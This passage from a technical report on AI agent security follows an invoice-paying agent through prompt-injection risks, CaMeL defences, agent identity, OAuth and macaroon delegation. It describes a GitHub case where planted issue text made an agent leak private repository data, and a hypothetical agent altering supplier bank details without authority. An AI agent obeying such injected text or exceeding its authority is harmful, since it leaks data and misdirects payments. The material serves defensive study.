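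In July 2026, Noma's researchers demonstrated a similar problem in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets an AI agent respond to events in a software project. GitHub stores projects in public or private repositories, and people report bugs or request changes by opening an "issue". According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

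Researchers put instructions in a public issue, and an agent copied material from a private repository into a public comment. The researchers didn't need a stolen password because the agent already had permission to read the issue, read the private repository and post a comment. No rule covered moving private text into a public place.

Press accounts differ on what kind of fault this was. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the fault to how the workflow was set up, while The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no code change can fix it. Both can be right, because without access to private repositories the agent could not have leaked them, but it could still have taken instructions from a stranger's issue.

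The combination is common in software development. *GitInject* (2026) points out that agents in automated code pipelines have to read text from outside contributors while holding a repository token, and that they can post comments or run commands.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish the delegation graph from the provenance graph, which helps to explain the leak. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and it shows no problem because the organisation gave the agent each permission it used. The provenance graph records where the content came from and where it went. It shows that a stranger's text prompted the agent to read a private repository, and that the private text then went to a public page.

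Surapani and colleagues argue that a decision needs both graphs at the moment of the tool call. The delegation graph shows what authority is available, and the provenance graph shows whether the content behind the call may use that authority. The Norland payment would fail on provenance if the account number came from an unverified email, and on delegation if someone had verified the number but the clerk had no right to order a payment of €18,400.

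An ordinary agent's output is hard to trace to particular inputs because the model processes them all together. Once it reads an email from a stranger, anything it writes may depend on that email, so a cautious system would have to treat every later action as untrusted.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, deals with this by dividing the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which builds on a two-model scheme he proposed in 2023. It works as follows:

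1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no emails or files, and writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a detail from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
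4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Values derived from it inherit the tags.
5. Before a tool call runs, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

CaMeL's name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but its "capabilities" are these tags, and differ from the unforgeable tickets of Hardy's design. For the clerk's request, the privileged model might write:

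```
for invoice in get_invoices_due("this week"):
    email = get_latest_email(invoice.supplier)
    account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the bank account", email)
    pay(account, invoice.amount)
```

A model writes the whole program before the agent opens any email. If an email contains hidden text asking the agent to forward the whole mailbox, the agent doesn't forward it, because the program has no line that forwards mail and the model that could write one never receives the text.

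An email can still supply the wrong account number for a payment. Willison's earlier scheme had this weakness, and CaMeL addresses it by tagging values with their source. The value `account` is tagged as coming from the mailbox, so a policy that accepts only accounts from the approved supplier records would block the payment. If the number came from the agent's memory instead, the policy would help only if the memory had recorded where the number came from.

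The reader tags address disclosure by listing who may see each piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar event, whose permitted readers depend on the user and the people invited. In the GitHub case, text from a private repository would carry a list of readers that excluded the public, so a policy could stop the agent from posting it.

### How well CaMeL works and what it costs

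The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel systems, with attacks hidden in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original result as defeating nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests support the claim about attacks better than the claim about task performance.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted the AgentDojo benchmark so that a main agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without the CaMeL defence and 0.2% when each agent used it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, but the paper cautions that attackers who adapt to a defence might do better.

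In all the attacks that still succeeded, one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another. The second agent's privileged model then treated that text as a trusted request, much as a stored memory can lose its source. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the agents a separate data channel that the privileged model cannot read, and none of the 949 attacks attempted on each model succeeded.

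But all of these tests ran with no policies on the tags. The figures therefore measure how well CaMeL stops text from altering the plan, not whether it would catch a wrong value in a sound plan. The Norland email can work without changing the plan, so the low attack rates are weak evidence of whether CaMeL would stop that payment.

Even without policies, CaMeL made agents less useful. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, it cut task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. If something unexpected turns up, a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step.

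Policies further reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. The policies blocked at least 17 of the other tasks, even though those tasks were harmless. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's success on the banking tasks, the part of AgentDojo closest to the work of an accounts office.

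Some of those blocks may be reasonable. A user who asks an agent to pay whatever bill is in a file has chosen to let the file determine who gets paid, and a strict policy can't check whether that was wise. A CaMeL system can prompt the user to approve such a call. Willison worries that people who face many of these requests will start agreeing to everything, and that few users can write good policies.

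CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o.

Garby and colleagues found two ways information can leak despite the tags. CaMeL updates a variable's tag when it runs a line that changes the variable. If a private bank balance causes the program to skip that line, the variable keeps its public tag, although its value now reveals something about the balance. The second leak comes from the software that restarts a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked the program can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

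Their own system tracks these dependencies more strictly, with computer-checked proofs that the tracking works. With its checks always on, it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. So the large drop in completed tasks under CaMeL's policies may not be inherent in the approach. In both successful attacks, the agent's plan had marked untrusted data as acceptable. The accounts office would want to reserve that decision for a person with authority over supplier details.

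Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect in this way, because the planner has to anticipate what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs with many alternative branches. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. The best models kept up to 57% of their normal performance. Attackers could not add new actions, but they could steer the agent between branches already in the plan. For example, if the plan included closing any cookie notice, an advertisement disguised as one could get the agent to click through to a malicious site.

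### When permitted reads add up to a disclosure

An agent can also reveal information it wasn't permitted to reveal, even if it reads only data it is allowed to read. Suppose the manufacturer lets its buyers see total spending on groups of suppliers but not the amount paid to any one supplier. A buyer asks the agent for June's spending on packaging and gets €61,200. The buyer then asks for the total excluding Norland and gets €42,800. The difference is €18,400, the amount of Norland's invoice.

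An agent that reads calendars, locations, emails and contacts may work out a relationship between two people that none of those sources states. Database researchers have long called this the inference problem. Systems that answer only statistical questions can limit it by examining the series of queries or adding random noise to the answers. Surapani and colleagues argue that these methods don't transfer directly to agents, which combine many kinds of information by reasoning in ordinary language.

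The intersection rule gives no protection here. If everyone in a channel may read all the sources, the rule lets the agent post what it concludes from them. CaMeL's tags have the same limitation, since a conclusion drawn from values that everyone may read will appear safe for everyone to read.

An agent may need more limits than a person with the same access, mostly because it can reach the same conclusions with less effort. Few employees would compare months of calendars and payment records out of curiosity, but an agent can do it in answer to a casual question. Surapani and colleagues list possible controls, including query budgets, limits on the purposes for which an agent may use data, and human approval for sensitive conclusions, but they regard none as a settled answer. The controls also restrict the ability that makes an agent useful, because the better it is at connecting information,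 the more it can infer that no single source contains.

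## Whose identity the agent acts under

The invoice agent queries the ledger under the name of a service account and pays suppliers with the company's bank key. Neither the account nor the key identifies the agent or the clerk who gave it the job. Suppose the agent sends €18,400 to the account in its memory, and in July the real Norland phones to ask for its money. The finance director opens the payment log to find out who made the payment, but the answer depends on whose identity the agent was using.

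### The same payment under three identities

The quickest way to set up the agent is to give it the clerk's login. The payment service then cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk, which is why security specialists call this impersonation. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), this has quickly become a common way to connect agents to company systems. An agent that runs on an employee's computer may inherit the employee's account without anyone handing over a password.

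The log would show that the clerk paid Norland. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that such an entry can't show whether the employee acted, the agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The clerk could be blamed for a payment they never saw, or could blame the agent for one they made. Companies want non-repudiation for payments, which means having evidence good enough that whoever ordered a transaction can't credibly deny it later. Stopping the agent also interrupts the clerk's work, because an administrator has to cancel the clerk's login and the clerk can't work until they have a new one.

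In the second arrangement, which the manufacturer has now, several programs share a service account. Say the payroll run and the refunds program use the same key as the agent. The log would show only that one of the three paid Norland. If the company cancels the key, nobody gets their wages until someone issues a new one and installs it everywhere. Microsoft warned in July 2026 guidance that secrets shared between agents erase accountability and make revocation slow and incomplete.

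In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) describes a hypothetical team that, on a tight deadline, connects a procurement agent through an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that nobody had the authority to place. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. The shared account explains only part of what went wrong. An agent with its own identity and the same broad permissions could have made the same changes, although the auditors would have traced them sooner.

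In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity and acts on the clerk's behalf. South (2025) argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that this arrangement should replace impersonation. The agent's software has to authenticate as the program it claims to be, and the clerk has to authenticate separately and agree to delegate particular permissions to it. The agent then presents a credential that names both, which it gets through token exchange. The credential can give the agent fewer permissions than the clerk has.

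| | The clerk's login | A shared service account | The agent's own identity, for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller, as the payment service identifies it | The clerk | The accounts software | The invoice agent, acting for the clerk |
| Log entry for the €18,400 | "Clerk paid Norland" | "Accounts software paid Norland" | "Invoice agent paid Norland for clerk" |
| What the company must switch off | The clerk's login and open sessions | A key that payroll and refunds also need | The agent's identity and its tokens |

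Stopping an agent's program does not switch off the identity it acts under. Summer Yue ended her agent's deletions by killing its processes, but that would not disable credentials the agent had already passed to another program. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 workshop where participants also raised this difficulty, noting that isolating one machine may not be enough to stop an agent that can reach many connected services.

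### Where the two names get lost

The third arrangement helps only if both names reach the service that carries out the action. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for offering tools and data to a model. Its first version had no authentication, but it has since adopted OAuth, a standard that lets a service give a program limited access without handing it a password. South notes that MCP had not fully standardised the next step, in which the tool's server calls another service for the agent, and that developers often wrote their own solution.

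For the invoice agent, the further service is the bank. The payment tool may identify the invoice agent as calling for the clerk, but then contact the bank with the company's key. The bank's log would show a payment by the manufacturer, and the finance director would have to match it to the tool's log. Microsoft recommends giving each job an identifier that appears in every log, from the agent's software to the tool call to the system behind it. It also recommends that each entry include the agent's identity, the role it used, the scope of its permissions, the resource, the action, the time and any user it acted for. It says that saving only the model's replies leaves an audit trail that is useless to investigators. Even a complete entry would not show that Norland's account number came from an email, so the company would also need the provenance record.

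Some work also isn't clearly done for any one person. The invoice agent might match bills to orders every night without being asked, then take instructions from three clerks in one chat the next morning. South observes that agents can switch between working independently and working for someone, and that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves several people with different permissions at once. An accurate log entry for the nightly job would leave the "on behalf of" field empty, so the company needs another way to decide who is responsible for the result.

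### How a program proves which program it is

An agent's name in a log is weak evidence of who acted if another program can use that name. Agents usually identify themselves with an API key, a fixed string sent with each request, or a bearer token, which grants access to whoever holds it. NIST's article points out that neither proves identity, because anyone with a copy can use it. Copies are often stored unencrypted in configuration files, logs and markdown files, the plain-text format OpenClaw uses for its memory.

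Workload identity avoids giving the program a permanent secret to look after. A workload is a running program, and SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of standards for naming workloads and proving their names. The invoice agent might be

`spiffe://manufacturer.example/accounts/invoice-agent`

When the agent's software starts, it requests proof of this name from a small service on the same machine. That service checks facts about the process that the operating system or cloud platform can confirm, such as which machine it is running on and which software package it started from. If these match what an administrator has registered, the software receives a private key and a certificate signed by the company's identity server. The certificate typically expires within hours and is replaced automatically, so a copy in last month's backup would no longer work.

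The certificate shows which program is calling. Permission usually comes separately, in an access token from an authorization server. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, and there are two common ways to tie it to its holder.

With mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates, whereas on an ordinary website only the server does. The authorization server writes a fingerprint of the agent's certificate into the token. The payment service checks that fingerprint against the certificate on the connection and rejects the token if they don't match.

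Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) does a similar job without client certificates. The agent's software creates a private key $sk$ and a public key $pk$, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key, $h = H(pk)$, into the token $T$. With every request, the software sends the token, the public key and a fresh signature

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(\text{method}, \text{address}, \text{time}, \text{id}, H(T))$$

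where the method and address say what kind of web request this is and where it is going, and the id is a value used only once. The payment service checks that $H(pk) = h$, that the signature is valid, and that the time is recent. It can also reject an id it has received before. A thief who copies the token can't produce the signature without $sk$, and a signature copied from an earlier request won't work for a different address or for long.

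According to NIST's article, DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft, but DPoP does not prevent every attack. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine may be able to use the agent's private key, and one who steals the authorization server's signing key can make new tokens tied to any holder. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* describes a similar attack, in which foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

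### A valid signature on the wrong payment

The attack in the Norland email works without stolen credentials, because the host program signs the agent's payment request with a genuine key. The certificate is current and the token belongs to its holder, so every check passes. DPoP's signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the account number and amount.

Workload identity also provides little information about the model. The checks establish which software package is running, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory and what it has recently read. An agent that starts following instructions in a stranger's email keeps the same certificate. A company could tie the identity more closely to the model version and the list of tools, and issue a new one whenever these change. It would then know more precisely which agent it was running, but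 still not whether the agent was doing what anyone intended.

Some credentials can't be traced to a known person or company. MCP used dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself with a server and obtain credentials. South calls this a critical security flaw because it fills the server's records with anonymous clients. A signature from one of them shows that the same client has returned, but doesn't identify who runs it.

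### Agents with owners

South and Microsoft both want companies to treat an agent as a principal in its own right. In Microsoft's more practical version, each agent gets a dedicated identity, a written statement of what it may do and why, and a named person who handles approvals and incidents. The company checks the agent before it starts work, replaces its credentials regularly, and has a procedure to suspend or retire it. That procedure has to invalidate the agent's tokens as well as its login, and Microsoft advises practising it in advance.

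An agent should normally keep the same identity from one task to the next, while its permissions are granted and withdrawn as needed. If it had a new name for every batch of invoices, it would be hard to review what it had done over a year. Naming an owner, such as the head of accounts, also makes clear who answers for the nightly matching job. When that person leaves, the company has to name a successor or retire the agent.

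Large companies already have much of what they need to manage agents' identities, since they use standard software to create and remove employees' accounts across many systems. South worries that each vendor will instead build its own identity system for agents, so developers will have to write a separate connection for each and security teams will have to learn the weaknesses of them all. Microsoft sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in what companies choose. Its advice is sensible, but it is based on familiar failures with other kinds of accounts, and Microsoft gives no figures for how much a dedicated identity reduces the harm agents do.

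One reply is that an agent needs a person's authority more than it needs an identity. Suppose the manufacturer has followed Microsoft's advice in full. On Wednesday the clerk asks the agent to pay the week's invoices. On Thursday the company finds that Norland's goods are faulty and decides to withhold payment. On Friday the agent's certificate is still valid, its role still allows payments and its token has renewed on schedule, but the company no longer wants it to pay Norland. Identity systems record who the agent is and what it may do, but they don't usually record the job somebody gave it or what should end that job. On this view, the company needs a record of the mandate itself, with its purpose and conditions, which someone can withdraw without changing anyone's login.

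The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Both reject impersonation, want the log to show the agent as itself alongside the person it acts for, and want to be able to stop the agent without locking that person out. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company that sent comments to NIST, would give the agent's computing environment an identity and a set of capabilities together. The camps still disagree about whether existing identity tools can get close enough if a company configures them well. Microsoft would grant higher privileges only while a particular workflow needs them. That helps, but a payment workflow doesn't end when someone in the warehouse finds faulty packaging, so the agent would keep its higher privileges.

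The reply seems right on that point, but a mandate has to name who may use it. If any program with a copy can use it, it is just another bearer token. Hardy's capabilities work roughly like that, since a service can accept one without checking who presents it. But a finance director tracing a missing €18,400 would still want to know who presented it.

### What NIST has proposed and what it has adopted

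In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems from commercial products, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to show how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, to agents. The paper consists largely of questions and sets no requirements. Its questions include which details an agent's identity should contain, whether those details should be fixed or change with the task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its identity to a human's. The first phase would cover agents inside organisations and exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

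The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session by the head of NIST's digital identity work. The NCCoE has since published a summary of the responses. In another talk, reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Galluzzo said that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or start afresh, and that more of them favoured adapting. The Digital Chamber, a trade body, argued for adapting them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, takes the same approach, but it is informational and not binding.

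The Digital Chamber also asked NIST to look beyond companies' internal agents, and the NCCoE has decided to include consumer uses. These are harder because a shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent. If the customer has shared a password with the agent, the shop may not be able to tell that an agent is using the account. According to NIST's August article, work on credentials that tie an agent to a consumer's identity is still at an early stage.

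On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles that draw on the comments. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. The principles are a starting point for the project and are not yet backed by a tested design.

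NIST's final guidance is about tokens in general. NIST (2026) published it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA on 15 September, mainly for federal agencies and cloud providers. It covers how to protect signing keys, verify tokens and manage them until they expire. MeriTalk reports that the final version added considerations for AI, but only high-level ones.

As of mid-November, the web page for the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. Galluzzo's session on 10 November still described the demonstration as planned. According to FedScoop, the NCCoE outlined in September how it would test agents' identities in software development and operations. The project is supposed to end with a practice guide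 containing worked examples from NIST's laboratory. Until the guide appears, the manufacturer can follow NIST's final advice on protecting the invoice agent's tokens, but will have to decide for itself what the agent's identity should contain.

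## How authority passes from a person to an agent and its sub-agents

The invoice agent may have its own name and certificate, but neither gives it the right to pay anybody. When the clerk asks it to pay the week's invoices, part of the clerk's authority has to reach the agent in a form that the payment service can check. If the agent hands the payments to a sub-agent, authority has to pass to the sub-agent in the same way. At each handover, the service may lose the ability to trace the authority to the clerk, or the recipient may get more authority than the task needs.

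### An OAuth grant

OAuth, the standard that MCP adopted, was built for simpler programs than agents. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the typical case of a traveller who wants an online calendar to read an itinerary from an airline's website. For the invoice agent, an OAuth grant would go like this:

1. The agent's software sends the clerk's browser to the company's authorization server, with a list of the permissions it wants.
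2. The server checks who the clerk is and shows the clerk the list.
3. If the clerk agrees, the server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code.
4. The agent's software trades the code for an access token.
5. It sends the token with each request to the payment service, which checks the token before it pays anyone.

The list in the first step usually consists of scopes, short strings such as `payments` that each stand for a set of operations and resources.

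The clerk has to be present only for the second and third steps. According to South and colleagues, a key requirement for OAuth was that access could continue while the user was away. That suits a calendar, but it also means the invoice agent's token still works after the clerk has gone home. With the scope `payments`, the agent can use that token to pay any supplier any amount the service allows.

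The clerk can't grant authority that the clerk lacks. If the clerk may order payments only up to €10,000, the authorization server should refuse to issue a token for €18,400 even when the clerk consents. It can do that only if it has a record of the clerk's limits.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, adds that OAuth assumes a single step, from one program to one service. But an agent may work through several other programs. Developers who use OAuth unmodified tend to fall back on impersonation or a broad, fixed key.

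### Exchanging one token for another

Token exchange deals with the longer route. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, describe how a program can trade the token it has for one that suits the next service. The request contains a subject token, which represents the person, and can also contain an actor token, which represents the program that will act for that person. The authorization server checks both and issues a new token. For the invoice agent, the contents might be:

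```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.manufacturer.example",
  "exp": 1781881200,
  "scope": "payments",
  "sub": "clerk@manufacturer.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/accounts/invoice-agent"
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it and the time it expires. The subject, `sub`, is the clerk, and the actor, `act`, is the agent. The server signs the whole token, so the agent can't edit it.

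The actor token is optional. If a developer leaves it out, the new token identifies only the clerk to the payment service, not the agent. This is the impersonation that the OpenID Foundation's white paper recommended replacing. A company that uses token exchange therefore may not have both names in its logs.

When the agent passes the payment to a sub-agent, the server can nest one actor inside another:

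```
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/accounts/payment-sub-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/accounts/invoice-agent"
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the one making the current request, and the inner one came before it. Under the standard, services must decide whether to allow a request based only on the token's main contents and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. If the manufacturer doesn't want a certain agent anywhere in the chain, its authorization server has to refuse the exchange, because the payment service isn't supposed to refuse a payment because of an earlier actor.

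The standard also does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Jones and colleagues say a server might narrow it, but leave the policy to each company. They add that an exchange creates no tight link between the two tokens, which makes it harder to withdraw a grant partway down a chain.

### Naming one payment

Even with both names in it, the token above still has the scope `payments`. Rich Authorization Requests, or RFC 9396, let a program ask for something much more specific. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, use a bank transfer as their main example. Adapted to the Norland invoice, the request would be:

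```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "18400.00" },
  "creditorName": "Norland Packaging",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(Norland's account number)" },
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 2231"
}
```

The authorization server shows these details to the clerk and, if the clerk agrees, attaches them to the token. The payment service then checks the payment against them. A payment to another supplier, or one of €19,400 to Norland, would fail this check. The details may not stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice, so the payment service should also track which grants it has already used.

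The account number is the weak spot. If the agent fills it in from memory, the clerk sees Norland's name next to a long string of digits from the March email and will probably agree. The token would then authorise a payment to the wrong account.

The standard offers a way around this by letting a program leave some details out of its request, which the authorization server or the user can add before the server issues the token. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a program asks for a medical record without knowing its number, and the user then picks the record. Similarly, the manufacturer could let the agent ask to pay invoice 2231 and have the server take the account number from the approved supplier records. Nothing in the agent's memory would then affect where the money went, although the supplier records would still have to be correct.

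Such precise requests are more work to set up than scopes. Somebody has to define each type of request, decide how to display it to the user and write the code that enforces it. Safe delegation also depends on checking whether one request is narrower than another, which is hard to do in software. For example, permission to "write" may include permission to read in one system but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, and they warn against having servers simply match the fields.

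### Each grant must fit inside the one before

Let $G_0$ be the clerk's authority, $G_1$ what the clerk passes to the agent and $G_2$ what the agent passes to its sub-agent. The rule is

$$G_2 \subseteq G_1 \subseteq G_0$$

so that no recipient holds more than the giver. Narrowing authority as it passes along is called attenuation.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, write the rule out in a form that software can check. A grant covers a set of labels $L$ for the kinds of data its holder may handle, a set of operations $O$, a set of destinations $S$ where data may go, and a number $d$ of further handovers. If the recipient's grant has a prime, the software allows the handover only when

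$$L' \subseteq L, \quad O' \subseteq O, \quad S' \subseteq S, \quad d' < d$$

The recipient's purpose must also fall within the giver's, so an agent that may only read the ledger can't create a sub-agent that pays suppliers.

In the inbox example from Surapani and colleagues, a read-only agent passed a stranger's payment request to a finance agent. The rule would stop the payment only if the finance agent had to use the authority it received with the request instead of its own credential.

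Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the rule with five office workflows and instructions hidden in what the agents read. One open model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases, and another did so in 44. The software outside the models blocked all of these actions. In 90 runs with longer conversations, it cut the leakage rate from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

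They also prove that if a grant allows data to go to a destination outsiders can see, no check that ignores the content and amount of data can prevent a leak there. For example, if the sub-agent may write the reference line on Norland's payment, it could put another supplier's prices in that line, and every set in the grant would still permit it. Attenuation therefore has to be combined with some check on what the agent sends.

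### How macaroons enforce the rule

With token exchange, the subset rule holds if the authorization server applies it each time, whereas macaroons build the rule into the credential. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents them as a safer version of the cookies that websites use to recognise a logged-in visitor. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions and a signature, and whoever holds it can add a restriction without contacting the service that issued the macaroon.

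The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The issuing service has a secret key $K$ and starts with

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id)$$

Each new restriction $c_i$ then changes the signature:

$$s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The old signature becomes the key for the new one, and the macaroon keeps only the latest.

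Suppose the payment service issues the accounts office a macaroon that covers all its payments. It contains $id$ and $s_0$. The office's software narrows it before giving it to the agent:

$$c_1 = \text{"account is in the approved supplier records"}, \qquad s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1)$$

The agent receives $id$, $c_1$ and $s_1$. Its host program narrows the macaroon again for the sub-agent that will make the Norland payment:

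$$c_2 = \text{"invoice 2231, at most €18,400"}, \qquad s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$$

The sub-agent receives $id$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $s_2$. When the sub-agent requests the payment, the service uses $id$ to look up $K$, recomputes the chain from $s_0$ to $s_2$ and compares the result with the signature it received. Then it checks the request against both restrictions. If the sub-agent asks to pay the account from the March email, the request fails $c_1$.

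If hidden text in an invoice leads the sub-agent to try for a larger payment, it has to remove $c_2$ and present $id$ and $c_1$ with the signature $s_1$. But it never received $s_1$, and it can't recover $s_1$ from $s_2$, because $s_1$ was the key used to compute $s_2$. If it deletes $c_2$ and still sends $s_2$, the service computes $s_1$ from $id$ and $c_1$, which doesn't match $s_2$. The sub-agent can easily add a restriction, though, because it has $s_2$. For example, it can add "before 5 pm on Friday" as $c_3$ and compute $s_3 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_2, c_3)$. Adding a more generous limit, such as €50,000, gains it nothing, because the service requires every restriction to hold.

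This works only if the sub-agent cannot get $s_1$. If one host program runs both agents and stores their credentials where either can read them, the sub-agent can use the broader macaroon. A thief who copies the narrower macaroon can also use it, unless one of its restrictions ties it to its holder's key.

A restriction can also require evidence from another service, which Birgisson and colleagues call their main innovation. The accounts office could require confirmation of Norland's account from the service that keeps the supplier records. The restriction would contain a new secret key, encrypted once for the records service and once for the payment service. After checking the account, the records service uses the key to sign a second macaroon, valid for perhaps a few minutes, and the agent presents both macaroons to the payment service. The payment service can verify the confirmation without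 any direct relationship with the records service, and whoever sent the March email couldn't produce that confirmation.

The main drawback is that only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the key $K$, and anyone who has $K$ can rewrite the restrictions. Public-key signatures avoid this problem but take longer. On the older processor that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature, a common public-key type, took 458. Both times are small compared with the seconds a language model may need.

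In the white paper, South presents the choice as one between central control and independence. Token exchange adds a call to the authorization server at every handover, but each call lets the company apply its policy, and access is easier to cut off. Macaroons and Biscuits, a newer kind of token, let agents narrow their authority offline, but the company may not know who ends up holding it. For an accounts office with a handful of agents, the added control seems worth the extra calls.

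### A delegation that the clerk signs

In the examples so far, a bank has to take the company's word that the clerk delegated the payment. South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which would let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has given it the permissions it needs.

The design extends OpenID Connect, which adds information about the user's identity to OAuth. The clerk logs in and gets an ordinary ID token. The clerk also registers the agent, which gets its own ID token. Then the clerk signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and contains the permissions and an expiry time. A service that receives the delegation token can check the clerk's signature and look up both identities.

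The agent's token can also state what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal gives the agent a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It suggests a diagnosis from the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the token had stated this limit, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

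South and colleagues don't trust a language model to enforce permissions written in ordinary language, because phrases such as "sensitive data" are too vague and an attacker may trick the model. They suggest that a person describe the limits in a sentence and a model turn it into formal rules about files, databases and tools. Ordinary software would enforce the rules after the person approved them. This is sensible, but it relies on the person noticing mistakes in rules they may not have been able to write.

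### Delegation Without Trust

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ask how much of this popular agent software provides. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and they count a system as safe only if the agent still can't exceed the authority it was given. They consider four threats:

- an agent that injected text turns into a confused deputy
- a stolen token that an attacker uses from somewhere else
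- an agent that injected text leads to obtain or use permissions its task doesn't need
- a compromised sub-agent that holds more authority than its part of the job requires

From these they derive eight requirements. The last column of the table gives their assessment of MCP's July 2026 authorization rules.

| Requirement | For the invoice agent | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | The payment leads back to the clerk | Partial |
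| Grants that can only narrow | The sub-agent gets no more than the agent had | None |
| Tokens tied to their holder | A copied token fails on another machine | Partial |
| Short-lived credentials | The token expires soon after the payment run | Full |
| Automatic replacement of keys | An old key stops working without anyone's help | Partial or none |
| Prompt revocation | The payment service soon learns of a cancelled grant | Partial or none |
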